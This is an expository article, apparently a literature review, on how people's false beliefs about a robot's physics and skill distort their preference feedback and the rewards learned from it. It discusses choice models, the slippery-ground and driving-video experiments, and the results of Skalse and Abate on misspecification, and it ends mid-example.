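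In some comparisons, the future makes no difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that regret gives the same predictions as the partial return if nothing is random, both clips start in the same state, and both run until the task is over. For the bootstrapped return, it is enough that both clips run until the task is over, because nothing is left to predict. For the cumulative advantage, the person must also correctly understand what each action does.

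### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy use a robot on a grid to show the effect of a belief. The person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, so each step subtracts one point and reaching the treasure adds many. Trajectory A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Trajectory B takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, so a model based on the partial return predicts that people will tend to prefer A.

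Most people would presumably prefer B, which brings the robot closer to the treasure. But someone with the same goal who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would prefer A.

An invented example illustrates the flip. The robot starts in the second of nine cells in a row, and a treasure worth ten points is in the ninth. Motion A ends in the first cell and motion B in the fourth. The value of each end state is ten minus the number of steps still needed to reach the treasure.

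| | Person believes the grid has edges | Person believes it wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| Steps still needed after A | 8 | 1 |
| Steps still needed after B | 5 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return of A | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Bootstrapped return of B | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Probability of preferring B ($\beta = 1$) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The cumulative advantage gives the same probabilities because both trajectories start in the same cell. The partial return gives B a probability of 0.27 whatever the person believes.

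Suppose the grid has edges but the person thinks it wraps around, and the learner uses the cumulative advantage with the true dynamics. The learner can explain the preference for A only by placing a large reward on the left, where the person wants nothing. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can conclude that the person expects good things to follow from the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, this learner still recovers the person's goal.

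### A robot that can't stop in time

People could easily misjudge how far a robot travels while braking. A robot that slows down at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. In an invented example with $a = 2$ metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop from one metre per second and 1 metre to stop from two. Suppose a person has seen it stop from the lower speed and assumes that doubling the speed doubles the distance. They would expect it to need 0.5 metres at two metres per second, half the true figure.

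The robot has to drive towards a shelf and reach a mark on the floor 0.8 metres in front of it. Each second before the mark costs one point, and hitting the shelf costs ten. After the mark, the robot brakes as hard as it can. The person compares two clips that both start from the same spot at two metres per second, the robot's top speed, and end at the mark:

- In the fast clip, the robot keeps its speed and reaches the mark after two seconds. It still needs 1 metre to stop, so it will hit the shelf.
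- In the slow clip, it slows to one metre per second on the way and takes three seconds. It needs 0.25 metres to stop and will be fine.

The person thinks the fast robot will stop with 30 centimetres to spare, so they expect to lose no more points after either clip. Someone who knows the right distance expects to lose ten points after the fast clip. The table gives the scores of the fast and slow clips, in that order, and the probability that each person prefers the fast clip.

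| Score | Person who expects 0.5 m | Person who knows it is 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 and −3; probability 0.73 | −2 and −3; probability 0.73 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 and −1; probability 0.73 | −9.99 and −0.99; probability 0.0001 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 and −3; probability 0.73 | −12 and −3; probability 0.0001 |

The cumulative advantage compares each clip with the best run from the same start. That run brakes slightly just before the mark, reaches it after about 2.01 seconds and stops just in time. The mistaken person thinks the fast clip is the best run.

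Under all three models, the mistaken person tends to prefer the fast clip, with the same probability in each. So we can't tell from this answer whether the person ignored the future or thought about it and got it wrong. The models' predictions differ only for the person who knows the physics.

The mistake also matters only when the mark is between 0.5 and 1 metre from the shelf, where the person approves of a robot that is about to hit it. If the mark were farther away, the fast robot would stop in time, as the person expects. If it were closer, they would correctly expect a crash. Clips that end with the robot far from any obstacle would not reveal the false belief, however many the person judged.

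Now suppose the person sees a clip that begins where the fast one ended. The robot brakes as hard as it can and hits the shelf at 0.9 metres per second. Someone who knows the stopping distance can see that the crash was already unavoidable, so the cumulative advantage is zero. Someone who believes half a metre is enough will probably think they saw the robot brake too gently, and may mark it down by the full ten points. The partial return and the bootstrapped return count the crash against the robot whichever belief the person holds.

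### Beliefs about the robot's skill

A person might also expect a crash because they think the robot is a bad driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), by Dandekar and colleagues, builds this into the choice model. Regret compares an action with the best that an ideal robot could do. Dandekar and colleagues replace the ideal robot with the one the person imagines, which follows a policy $\pi_H$:

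$$G_{\text{belief}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[ Q^{\pi_H}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi_H}(s_t) \right]$$

$V^{\pi_H}(s)$ is the reward the imagined robot would collect from state $s$, and $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$ is the reward it would collect if it first took action $a$. A term can now be positive, because the robot may do better than the person expected.

Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short path near a cliff or a longer one. A competent driver could continue safely from the end of the short path, but a poor one would go over the edge. If the car will still drive badly after training, a person comparing the paths is better off preferring the longer one. They also tested whether beliefs about an agent's abilities affect human participants' choices. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, similarly propose interpreting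 feedback using a model of what the evaluator believes about an AI system's behaviour.

Beliefs about skill concern which actions the robot will choose ($\pi_H$), while beliefs about physics concern what those actions will do ($T_H$). One way to separate them in the shelf example is to ask whether a perfect driver with the same brakes could stop in time. The problem is physics if a perfect driver couldn't stop, and skill if a perfect driver could but this robot won't.

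The two kinds of belief can produce the same answer because both affect the expected future reward. Suppose the person still thinks that half a metre is enough, but sees a 30 per cent chance that the robot will brake too late from two metres per second. They expect to lose another three points after the fast clip, so its score falls to −5, while the slow clip scores −3. They now choose the slow clip, which is the right answer, with probability 0.88, even though their belief about physics is still wrong. Any chance of late braking above 10 per cent would make them more likely to choose the slow clip than the fast one.

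If engineers then convinced this person that the robot always brakes on time, the person would switch back to preferring the fast clip, so better information about the robot's skill would make the answer worse. The robot's skill also changes as it trains, but its stopping distance stays the same unless somebody changes the robot or the floor. A person who was right to distrust the robot in the first round of training may be too cautious by the tenth.

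The boundary between skill and physics depends partly on how engineers define an action. If "brake" means a certain force on the wheels, a controller that applies the force too late lacks skill. If "brake" means a command to a built-in controller, the same delay counts as physics. People who judge a robot are unlikely to know which definition its engineers chose, so asking them about its "abilities" may elicit beliefs about both skill and physics.

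### Which score fits people best

The partial return is still the most common model, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats it and regret as the two mainstream ones. In the best direct comparison of the two, Knox and colleagues showed people clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. They analyzed 1,812 answers from 50 people.

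The table gives each model's average penalty, $-\ln P$, on answers that it was not fitted to. Lower is better.

| Model | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicts people's answers better than the partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. A model would get regret's penalty of 0.573 if it always gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 56 per cent. For the partial return, that probability is 54 per cent. Both are low partly because people could answer "same", and no model can beat a coin flip on those answers. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, changed none of the penalties.

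The model with free weights is the most informative about physics. Relative to a weight of 1 on the partial return, the best fit put 0.94 on the value of the clip's last state and −0.53 on the value of its first. Those two weights would be 0 and 0 under partial return alone, 1 and −1 under regret, and 1 and 0 under a bootstrapped return based on optimal values. So people cared about the future after the clip almost as much as about the clip itself, and their allowance for the starting position was about halfway between those of regret and the bootstrapped return.

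Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Christiano and colleagues' results suggest the same. They learned rewards using the partial return, and Marklund and Van Roy observe that these included rewards people were only anticipating.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the last frame, but much weaker evidence about people with false beliefs. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules of the grid, let them drive the van and then tested them, including on what happens when the van runs into a house. They excluded 58 of the 143 participants because of their test answers and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The exclusions make sense for a study of choice models, but they removed many of the people most likely to have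 the wrong internal dynamics model.

The researchers also calculated the values of states from the true rules of the grid, although they had designed it so that people would struggle to find the best route. Values based on what each participant believed might improve the fit. The van's moves had no random outcomes, so these data can't separate regret from the change in expected return. The data also don't test the bootstrapped return in its general form, which uses whatever future the person expects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that model to future work, and Marklund and Van Roy test it only on simulated people.

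There may be no single best model of how people compare motions, because people can judge in more than one way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people could move their answers towards a chosen model, and that in some cases rewording the question was enough. How much people's beliefs about physics affect their answers may therefore depend on whether they are asked what happened in the clip or how well the robot acted.

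## Experiments that change people's beliefs and measure their feedback

If people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends, changing their beliefs about the robot's world should change which motion they prefer. Two experiments have tested this. In one, researchers told people that the ground was either stable or slippery. In the other, researchers showed people a car driving well or badly. People's feedback changed in both experiments. But the researchers supplied these beliefs, so it is much less clear how far the results apply to mistakes people make on their own.

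### Planning a walk across slippery ground

Shaheen, West and Zhang published the experiment about physics in August 2026 in the proceedings of the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI. Their 211 participants helped a character called Elfie the Elf plan a walk to a cookie. Elfie had to cross a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes in it.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, because the researchers wanted to keep each person's belief from changing. Someone who watched Elfie walk safely along an edge might have stopped believing that the edge was slippery. So participants had to imagine what would happen, as people do whenever they judge a robot's plan.

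Everyone had the same goal of reaching the cookie without falling into a hole. For each of 20 maps, the researchers worked out the best path on stable ground, where Elfie always goes where she means to, and on slippery ground, where a tile next to a hole has a one in three chance of sending her into it. Each step loses one point, a fall loses 100, and the cookie earns ten. The average loss from a step beside a hole is therefore one point on stable ground but more than 30 on slippery ground, which makes even a long detour worthwhile. The researchers chose maps on which the two best paths started with the same three steps and then moved far apart.

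The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants saw pictures of both dry grass and ice with snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to play on one of them.
2. Participants looked at two plans, one beside the holes and one well away from them, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each. They also drew paths of their own. These answers served as a baseline.
3. Each person read one of two messages, again chosen at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and explained that cliff edges were completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs.
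4. Participants rated the chance of slipping again. Their rating of the plan beside the holes was the measure of what they now believed.
5. They played three games in random order, with five scored maps in each.

The games covered three kinds of feedback that robots learn from. In the comparison game, people chose between two paths, one generated for stable ground and one for slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned path to change it. In the stopping game, they could place up to five obstacles, and Elfie kept the part of her plan before an obstacle and replanned the rest. In the last two games, three of the five starting paths didn't suit the ground in the pictures, to give people a reason to change them.

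To put all three games on one scale, Shaheen and colleagues measured how closely each person's paths resembled the two kinds of best path. They used dynamic time warping, a method that lines up the points of two paths even if one is longer and then adds up the gaps between them. The score was

$$Y = \frac{\bar d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - \bar d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{stable}}$ is the average distance from paths suited to stable ground and $\bar d_{\text{slippery}}$ the average distance from paths suited to slippery ground. The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose paths lie 100 from the stable-ground paths and 20 from the slippery-ground paths scores 102.5. With the distances swapped, the score is 22.5. A high score therefore means cautious feedback. The researchers finally rescaled the scores so that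 one unit was one standard deviation across the sample.

### How much of the effect went through belief

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, a difference in feedback between the two groups shows that the messages caused it. Shaheen and colleagues also wanted to know whether the messages worked by changing beliefs. For this they used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that goes through some intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, describe the usual version, which fits two equations for average outcomes:

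$$M = i_1 + aX, \qquad Y = i_2 + c'X + bM$$

Here $X$ is the message (1 for stable ground, 0 for slippery), $M$ is the slip rating, $Y$ is the feedback score, and $i_1$ and $i_2$ are constants. The message changes the rating by $a$, and each unit of rating changes the feedback by $b$. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y = (i_2 + b\,i_1) + (c' + ab)X$$

so the total effect of the message is $c' + ab$. The product $ab$ is the *indirect effect*, which goes through the belief, and $c'$ is the *direct effect*, which is everything else.

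Shaheen and colleagues ran the analysis separately for grass and ice, adjusting for baseline answers and the order of the games. All results are in standard deviations.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the stable-ground message on the slip rating, $a$ | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of the slip rating on feedback, $b$ | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, $ab$ | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
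| Direct effect, $c'$ | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On both grass and ice, people who read that the ground was stable thought slipping was less likely and gave bolder feedback. The total effect on feedback, direct plus indirect, was about one standard deviation in each case, which is large. The indirect effect, through the slip rating, made up a little over half of the total on grass and about a third on ice.

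The messages also affected ratings more than the pictures did. People who saw ice but read that the ground was stable lowered their ratings a great deal, though less than people who saw grass did.

### Was it really the belief?

The total effect is hard to dispute. Both messages described only the ground, without changing the goal, and people's feedback shifted by about a standard deviation. A learner that assumes everyone knows the true dynamics would have to attribute that shift to a difference in what people want.

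The split into direct and indirect effects is less certain, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs. They assigned a message, and each person then formed their own idea of how slippery the ground was. Timid people may both rate slipping as more likely and prefer longer paths, without the rating causing the preference. Suppose that, among people who read the same message, timidity has a correlation of 0.6 with both the rating and the caution of the path. The rating and the path's caution would then have a correlation of 0.36 even if the belief had no effect on the path. That is about as strong as the link in the trial, although the baseline measures should have reduced this problem.

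The messages could also have changed people's mood. "BE CAREFUL!" may make someone generally cautious, which would raise their slip rating and lengthen their path. Statisticians call a variable like this a post-treatment confounder, because the treatment affects it. In many simulations, Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues found that leaving out such a variable biased the estimates with every method of analysis they used.

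More data from the same design would not settle the matter, because *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that the data contain no information about whether the key assumption holds. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimate would change if there were a hidden common cause. Shaheen and colleagues don't report a sensitivity analysis. The 2010 paper's method would have helped only with causes that were present before the message, such as timidity, and not with a mood that the message produced.

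The estimated indirect effect may also be too small. The measure of belief is one answer on a five-point scale about one plan, which must be a rough guide to what someone thinks about 15 different maps. Random error in such a measure usually makes $b$ too small and moves some of the belief's real effect into $c'$. So the remaining direct effects don't show that something other than belief had an effect, and the true indirect effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

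Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Shaheen and colleagues say they reduced this risk by describing the ground instead of telling people which path to choose. Most of the text does this, but "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" are instructions that they could easily have left out.

Still, demand effects are probably too small to explain the whole result. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated cues about the result they expected. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.31). The total effect in the slippery-ground trial is about five times that average. However, demand effects varied between studies, so the average is only a rough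 guide to their size in this trial.

### Three games and two kinds of ground

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the effect is consistent across comparisons, corrections and stopping. They base this on finding no statistically significant difference between games in either the direct effect of the message or the effect of the slip rating (p ≥ 0.428 on grass and p ≥ 0.120 on ice).

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner) points out that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to distinguish these cases by choosing the smallest difference that would matter and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. The trial has no such test for the games and gives no separate estimate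 for each one, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect would remain for someone interested only in comparisons, the most common way of teaching a robot from preferences.

The indirect effect was 0.267 standard deviations stronger on grass than on ice, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.641 stronger to 0.102 weaker. The average indirect effect across the two settings was 0.460, so the pictures may have made no difference or one larger than the average effect. The researchers call the relationship "invariant across visual contexts" in the abstract, but their data show only that an indirect effect appeared in both settings.

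On ice, people gave slightly more cautious feedback in the first game than in the third, a difference of 0.168 standard deviations. They may have become tired or got used to the task. Or a belief taken from a few lines of text may begin to fade within half an hour, which would be a reason to expect different results from beliefs that people have held for years.

### Students, elves and real misconceptions

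The participants had an average age of 20, and 97 per cent were affiliated with Arizona State University. About 71 per cent had little or no familiarity with AI, and many took part for course credit. Older people would probably also heed a warning about slippery ground, so the narrow sample probably casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Students are used to reading and following instructions, while people who judge robot videos all day may skim them.

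A more serious limitation is that nobody in the trial had a misconception. Elfie never walked anywhere, so there were no true dynamics for participants to be wrong about. They used information from a source they had good reason to trust. The trial shows that feedback depends on beliefs about dynamics. To conclude that people's real errors distort feedback, we must also assume that people use their own mistaken beliefs the same way they use a fact they have just read.

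Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say their manipulation was drastic, that real misconceptions may be subtler, and that physical robots may produce more complicated misunderstandings than a grid does. They expect the effect to carry over to more complex settings but leave testing this to future work. They also accept that watching a robot act could correct some false beliefs, but argue that cautious people may never let the robot try the action that would prove them wrong.

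It is tempting to assume that a subtler belief would have a proportionally smaller effect. If $b$ is causal and the relationship is a straight line, a misconception that raised the slip rating by a third of a standard deviation would make feedback more cautious by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations. But choices between paths don't have to follow a straight line. Suppose that a short path passes three tiles beside holes and the detour takes six extra steps. If each of the three tiles has a chance $p$ of causing a fall, the short path loses about $300p$ points to falls and the detour loses six to the extra steps. The detour is better whenever

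$$300p > 6, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.02$$

Someone who shares the researchers' point values should therefore choose the same path whether they think the chance is 5 per cent or 33 per cent, but the other path if they think it is 1 per cent. A mistake about the chance affects the choice only if it crosses the threshold, so a small mistake can change the choice when a much larger one doesn't.

### Watching a car crash before judging its driving

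The other experiment concerned beliefs about skill. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues used videos from CARLA, a driving simulator, and randomly divided people into three groups. One group began by watching a car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another began by watching a car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no introductory video.

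All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car on the same route for the same length of time, and all the driving was legal. In one clip the car saved time by doing something that would be dangerous if it went wrong, and in the other it drove more carefully. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, so that they would think about how the car might behave later as well as what they had just seen.

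People who had watched the crash preferred the careful clips more than people who had watched the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The size of the difference, by a measure called Cliff's delta, was 0.31. To calculate it, one compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

$$\delta = P(\text{crash group more cautious}) - P(\text{crash group less cautious})$$

If there are no ties, a value of 0.31 means that a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the good-driving group about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect.

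Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video (p = 0.229 for the crash group and p = 0.847 for the good-driving group). The p-values suggest that the people without a video fell between the other two groups, somewhat closer to the good-driving group, but the study doesn't show which video changed people's answers, or whether both did. The results therefore give little idea of how far ordinary judges, who have seen neither video, are from an accurate view of the car.

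The evidence that the videos changed beliefs is also rather indirect. After the introductory video, participants wrote which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4, a language model, rated each answer for safety from one to ten stars. Answers from the crash group got lower ratings. But people who have just watched a car crash will naturally write about crashing, whatever they expect the car to do after more training. The evidence from Elfie's planners is more direct, because they answered a question about what would happen.

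The study also cannot separate participants' beliefs about the car's driving skill from their beliefs about its physics. A car may drift across lanes because its steering software is poor or because its tyres are worn, and the video looks the same in both cases. Participants who preferred the careful clips may have had either cause in mind.

### What the filtering did

The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 138. Most of the others failed attention checks in which one car drove normally while the other hit a guardrail or ran a red light. To stay in the study, participants had to strongly prefer the normal driving and say they were extremely confident. This left 146 people, and the researchers removed eight at random so that each group had 46.

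The attention checks excluded 44 per cent of participants, which is a lot, and they were about the same thing as the study, how much people mind dangerous driving. Someone who paid attention but was only fairly sure that running a red light was worse would have been excluded. The final sample therefore leans towards people with firm opinions about safety. If people answered the checks after the introductory video, the video may also have affected who passed. The groups had 46, 50 and 50 people left after the checks, which is reassuring if they started at similar sizes.

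The filter on individual answers is more worrying. Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence, and averaged these for each person. The introductory videos could easily have changed people's confidence, in which case the filter would have kept different answers in different groups.

Counting only the confident answers could make two groups with the same preferences appear to differ. Suppose, as an invented example, that people prefer the careful clip in seven of the 15 pairs and the fast clip in eight, whichever video they have seen. After the crash video, they feel extremely confident about six of the careful choices and two of the fast ones. After the good-driving video, they feel extremely confident about three of the careful choices and six of the fast ones. The crash group then prefers the careful clip in 75 per cent of its confident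 answers, and the other group does so in 33 per cent. A robot that learned from all the answers would receive the same preferences from both groups.

Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter by saying that, in their experience with online platforms, low confidence often means someone has rushed or lost interest, especially when each answer requires watching two videos. If that happened here, the filter removed noise, and the full data would show the same effect with more scatter. They also argue that their statistical tests were strict and that a less conservative analysis would probably strengthen the result. They may be right about the tests, but strict tests don't correct for a filter that works differently in each group. Reporting the result for all the answers alongside the filtered one would have helped a good deal.

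The safest conclusion is that watching a single video changed how cautious attentive people's confident answers were. This supports the idea that beliefs about a robot affect preferences. It is weaker evidence about the data a robot company would collect, because that data would normally include hesitant answers too.

### The missing study of natural misconceptions

No published study seems to have measured both people's existing misconceptions about physics and their preferences over robot motion, real or simulated. Gong and Zhang's coffee robot study tested a method of learning from people with false beliefs, which is a different question. The psychologists who documented people's errors about how bombs fall and wheels roll did not ask participants how a robot should behave.

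The closest experiment used virtual reality. In *The Body Scaling Effect and its Impact on Physics Plausibility*, Pouke, Center and colleagues (2022) showed 40 people a doll-sized robot that dropped three soda-can tabs and threw two more across a book. People watched the same movements under normal gravity and under a fifth of normal gravity, then said which version had matched their expectations.

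Most people wrongly chose the version with weak gravity. The researchers ran the test with and without an illusion, created through touch, of having a doll-sized body. Weak gravity received 28 of 40 votes with the illusion and 30 without it. The researchers had expected people to choose the correct version without the illusion, and they could not fully explain why most people didn't.

The formula for a falling object suggests what may have misled people. An object dropped from height $h$ takes

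$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

to reach the ground. A tab dropped from 20 centimetres lands after 0.20 seconds. With a fifth of the gravity it takes 0.45 seconds, which is also how long a real object takes to fall one metre. The weak gravity made the little robot's tabs fall as if the robot were the size of a person. People seem to expect small things to move like large ones.

People can know the right answer and still find it surprising. In earlier experiments by the same group, people dropped and threw the tabs themselves in virtual worlds that made them feel tiny or enormous. According to *The Plausibility Paradox for Resized Users in Virtual Environments* (2021), most of those who picked the true physics as realistic still found the tabs' behaviour surprising. When people were a tenth of their normal size, about 70 per cent thought the wrong physics was realistic, but about 90 per cent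 said it matched their expectations better. The wording of the question affected their answers, as it does when people compare robot clips.

A person who trains a small robot might therefore think that it drops things too abruptly, even when they are falling normally under gravity. But this is a guess, because Pouke and colleagues asked people which motion they expected, not which they would want the robot to produce. Someone may notice that a tab falls oddly fast and still not penalize the robot for it.

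Other studies measure beliefs about robots without measuring preferences. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) notes that people easily underestimate a robot's inertia. Its participants steered a robot arm that tried to teach them to control it better. The lander study by Reddy and colleagues also relied on steering. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), people guessed the weight of an object from the way a robot arm carried it. They judged mainly by speed and thought faster objects were lighter. This rule will often be wrong, because an engineer can set an arm to carry a light cup slowly. It could mislead someone who wants a robot to handle heavy things with care, but the study did not ask which motions people preferred.

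The results of a combined study are hard to predict. *Tangled Physics*, a paper about how people reason about knots, notes that many of the classic errors shrink when people see animated scenes. Judges who watch complete clips may therefore make far fewer mistakes than Elfie's planners would if they had to guess how slippery the ice was. But most of the people who watched the doll-sized robot still chose the wrong gravity, even though they saw a complete animation.

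Inaccurate intuitions about physics are a problem for Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback, which relies on viewers to spot a simulator's errors. *RENEW* (2026), which uses this method, distinguishes between asking which motion is more realistic and asking which is better. A person may prefer a simulated robot that goes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, even though they know that walls are solid.

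The missing study could include both kinds of question about a robot that brakes in front of a shelf. Participants would first estimate the robot's stopping distance at different speeds, then choose between fast and slow approaches. If those who underestimated the distance chose the fast approach more often, that would link a natural misconception to a preference. It would not show that the misconception caused the preference, because people who like fast robots may also be optimistic about brakes. To test causation, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants the true stopping distances before they chose. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how much of the preference for the fast approach came from the mistake.

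## What the robot learns when it assumes the person's physics is right

If a false belief about physics changes someone's answers, a learner that assumes matched dynamics will infer a reward the person doesn't have. A small invented example, similar to the maps in the slippery-ground trial, shows how this happens.

A person compares two plans for a robot. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal, but a fall ends the run with a total score of −100. The short plan takes 8 steps, 4 of them on tiles beside a drop. The detour takes 12 steps and stays away from the drop. If the robot doesn't fall, the short plan scores 2 and the detour scores −2.

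### One belief that is too cautious and one that is too bold

Suppose the ground is firm, but the person thinks each edge tile has a 5 per cent chance of sending the robot over the drop. They expect it to get past all four tiles with probability $0.95^4$, or about 0.815, so they value the short plan at

$$0.815 \times 2 + 0.185 \times (-100) \approx -16.9$$

and choose the detour. The learner knows that the ground is firm and assumes the person knows it too. It can then explain the choice only by a dislike of something on the short plan. If the reward function can include a penalty $x$ for each edge tile, the detour scores higher when $2 - 4x < -2$, which means that $x$ must be more than 1.

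This comparison alone does not show how much more. If the person also judges plans with longer detours, which they find harder to choose between, the fitted penalty will settle at about 4.7, even though the person has nothing against edges. At that penalty, the short plan scores −16.9.

Now suppose the ground really is slippery, with a 5 per cent chance of a fall on each edge tile, but the person thinks it is firm. They choose the short plan. The learner knows about the slipping, so it has to explain why anyone would accept an 18.5 per cent chance of a fall to save four steps. If a fall ends the run with a total of $-F$, the choice makes sense when

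$$0.815 \times 2 - 0.185F > -2$$

which gives $F$ below about 20, although the person would put it at 100. Closer comparisons would make the estimate even worse. This person ignores falls altogether, so the value that best fits their answers makes a fall about as good as reaching the goal.

### Moving the robot

The table shows how both learned rewards perform in new environments. One has a penalty of 4.7 per edge tile and the correct total of −100 for a fall, which the engineers supplied by hand. The other has no edge penalty, and a fall ends the run with a total of only −15. The short plan is the same in each environment as before. Losses are average points per run, scored by what the person really wants.

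| Place | Better plan | Robot with the edge penalty | Robot with the cheap fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground, 12-step detour | Short | Takes the detour and loses 4 | Takes the better plan |
| Firm ground, 24-step detour | Short | Takes the detour and loses 16 | Takes the better plan |
| 5% slip, 12-step detour | Detour | Takes the better plan | Takes the short plan and loses 14.9 |
| 30% slip, 24-step detour | Detour | Takes the better plan | Takes the short plan and loses 61.5 |

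The edge penalty makes the robot waste time on detours wherever edges are safe. A low penalty for falling does no harm on firm ground, so engineers who tested a robot with that penalty only on dry floors would find nothing wrong with it. That robot falls in 76 per cent of its runs in the last environment.

The robot with the edge penalty does well on slippery ground only because the engineers specified how many points a fall loses. It could not have learned this number from plans on firm ground, because the learner gives falls there a probability of zero, so any value for a fall fits the answers equally well. The edge penalty also doesn't change with the chance of slipping. When that chance is 30 per cent, stepping on one edge tile loses about 30 points on average, but the penalty is still 4.7.

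### Why held-out answers don't reveal the error

Engineers can test a learned reward by holding back some of the person's answers and checking how well the reward predicts them. This test will not show that the edge penalty is a mistake, because the person gave the held-back answers under the same false belief.

If a plan returns 2 points when nobody slips, the person who fears slipping marks it down by 5.1, 9.9, 14.5 or 18.9 points for one, two, three or four edge tiles. The corresponding learned penalties are 4.7, 9.5, 14.2 and 18.9 points. The two never differ by more than half a point, so the learned reward predicts nearly all of this person's choices.

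The person's real objective would do much worse on the same test, because it predicts, when combined with the true physics, that they will choose the short plan, and they don't. An engineer who picks the reward with the best held-out accuracy will therefore pick the wrong one. Answers about ground that the person judges correctly would be more useful, because there the edge penalty would wrongly predict that the person avoids edges.

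### No guarantee for even a small mismatch

Most of the theory on such errors comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The function $g$ turns a reward into the way the person really behaves, and $f$ turns it into the way the learner assumes they behave. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ for which

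$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Such a learner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, so it would pass any held-out test. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if the learned reward $R_h$ is always close enough to the true reward $R^*$. In their 2023 paper, "close enough" means that both rewards have the same best policies, or rank all policies in the same order. They prove that almost no sensible $f$ meets either standard if its transition function differs from the one in $g$.

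The proof relies on rewards that cancel out on average. Suppose that someone gains 50 points whenever the robot crosses a certain tile safely and loses 950 if it slips. If they think the chance of slipping is 5 per cent, the tile is worth nothing to them on average:

$$0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 950 = 0$$

Suppose a person believes that crossing a tile has a 5 per cent chance of losing 950 points and otherwise gains 50. The average is then zero, so they neither seek out the tile nor avoid it, and the learner concludes that it has no value. But if the true chance of a loss is 4 per cent, the average is $0.96 \times 50 - 0.04 \times 950 = 10$, and the robot should cross the tile whenever it can. If both rewards were ten times larger, the robot would miss an average of 100 points for every crossing it skipped, although the person's belief would still be wrong by only one percentage point.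 Changing the rewards for different outcomes while keeping their average the same under a given set of probabilities is called *S′-redistribution*.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct transition function need not give a nearly correct result. In 2023 they had presumed that it would, but left the question open. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits how much a robot can lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other.

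They prove that if the two transition functions differ at all, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is no better than a randomly chosen reward typically achieves.

The paper illustrates this with a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The person believes the ground is slippery, so that a robot told to go right will go right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The ground is actually firm. The following pair of rewards, with numbers made up for this example, has the property that the paper describes:

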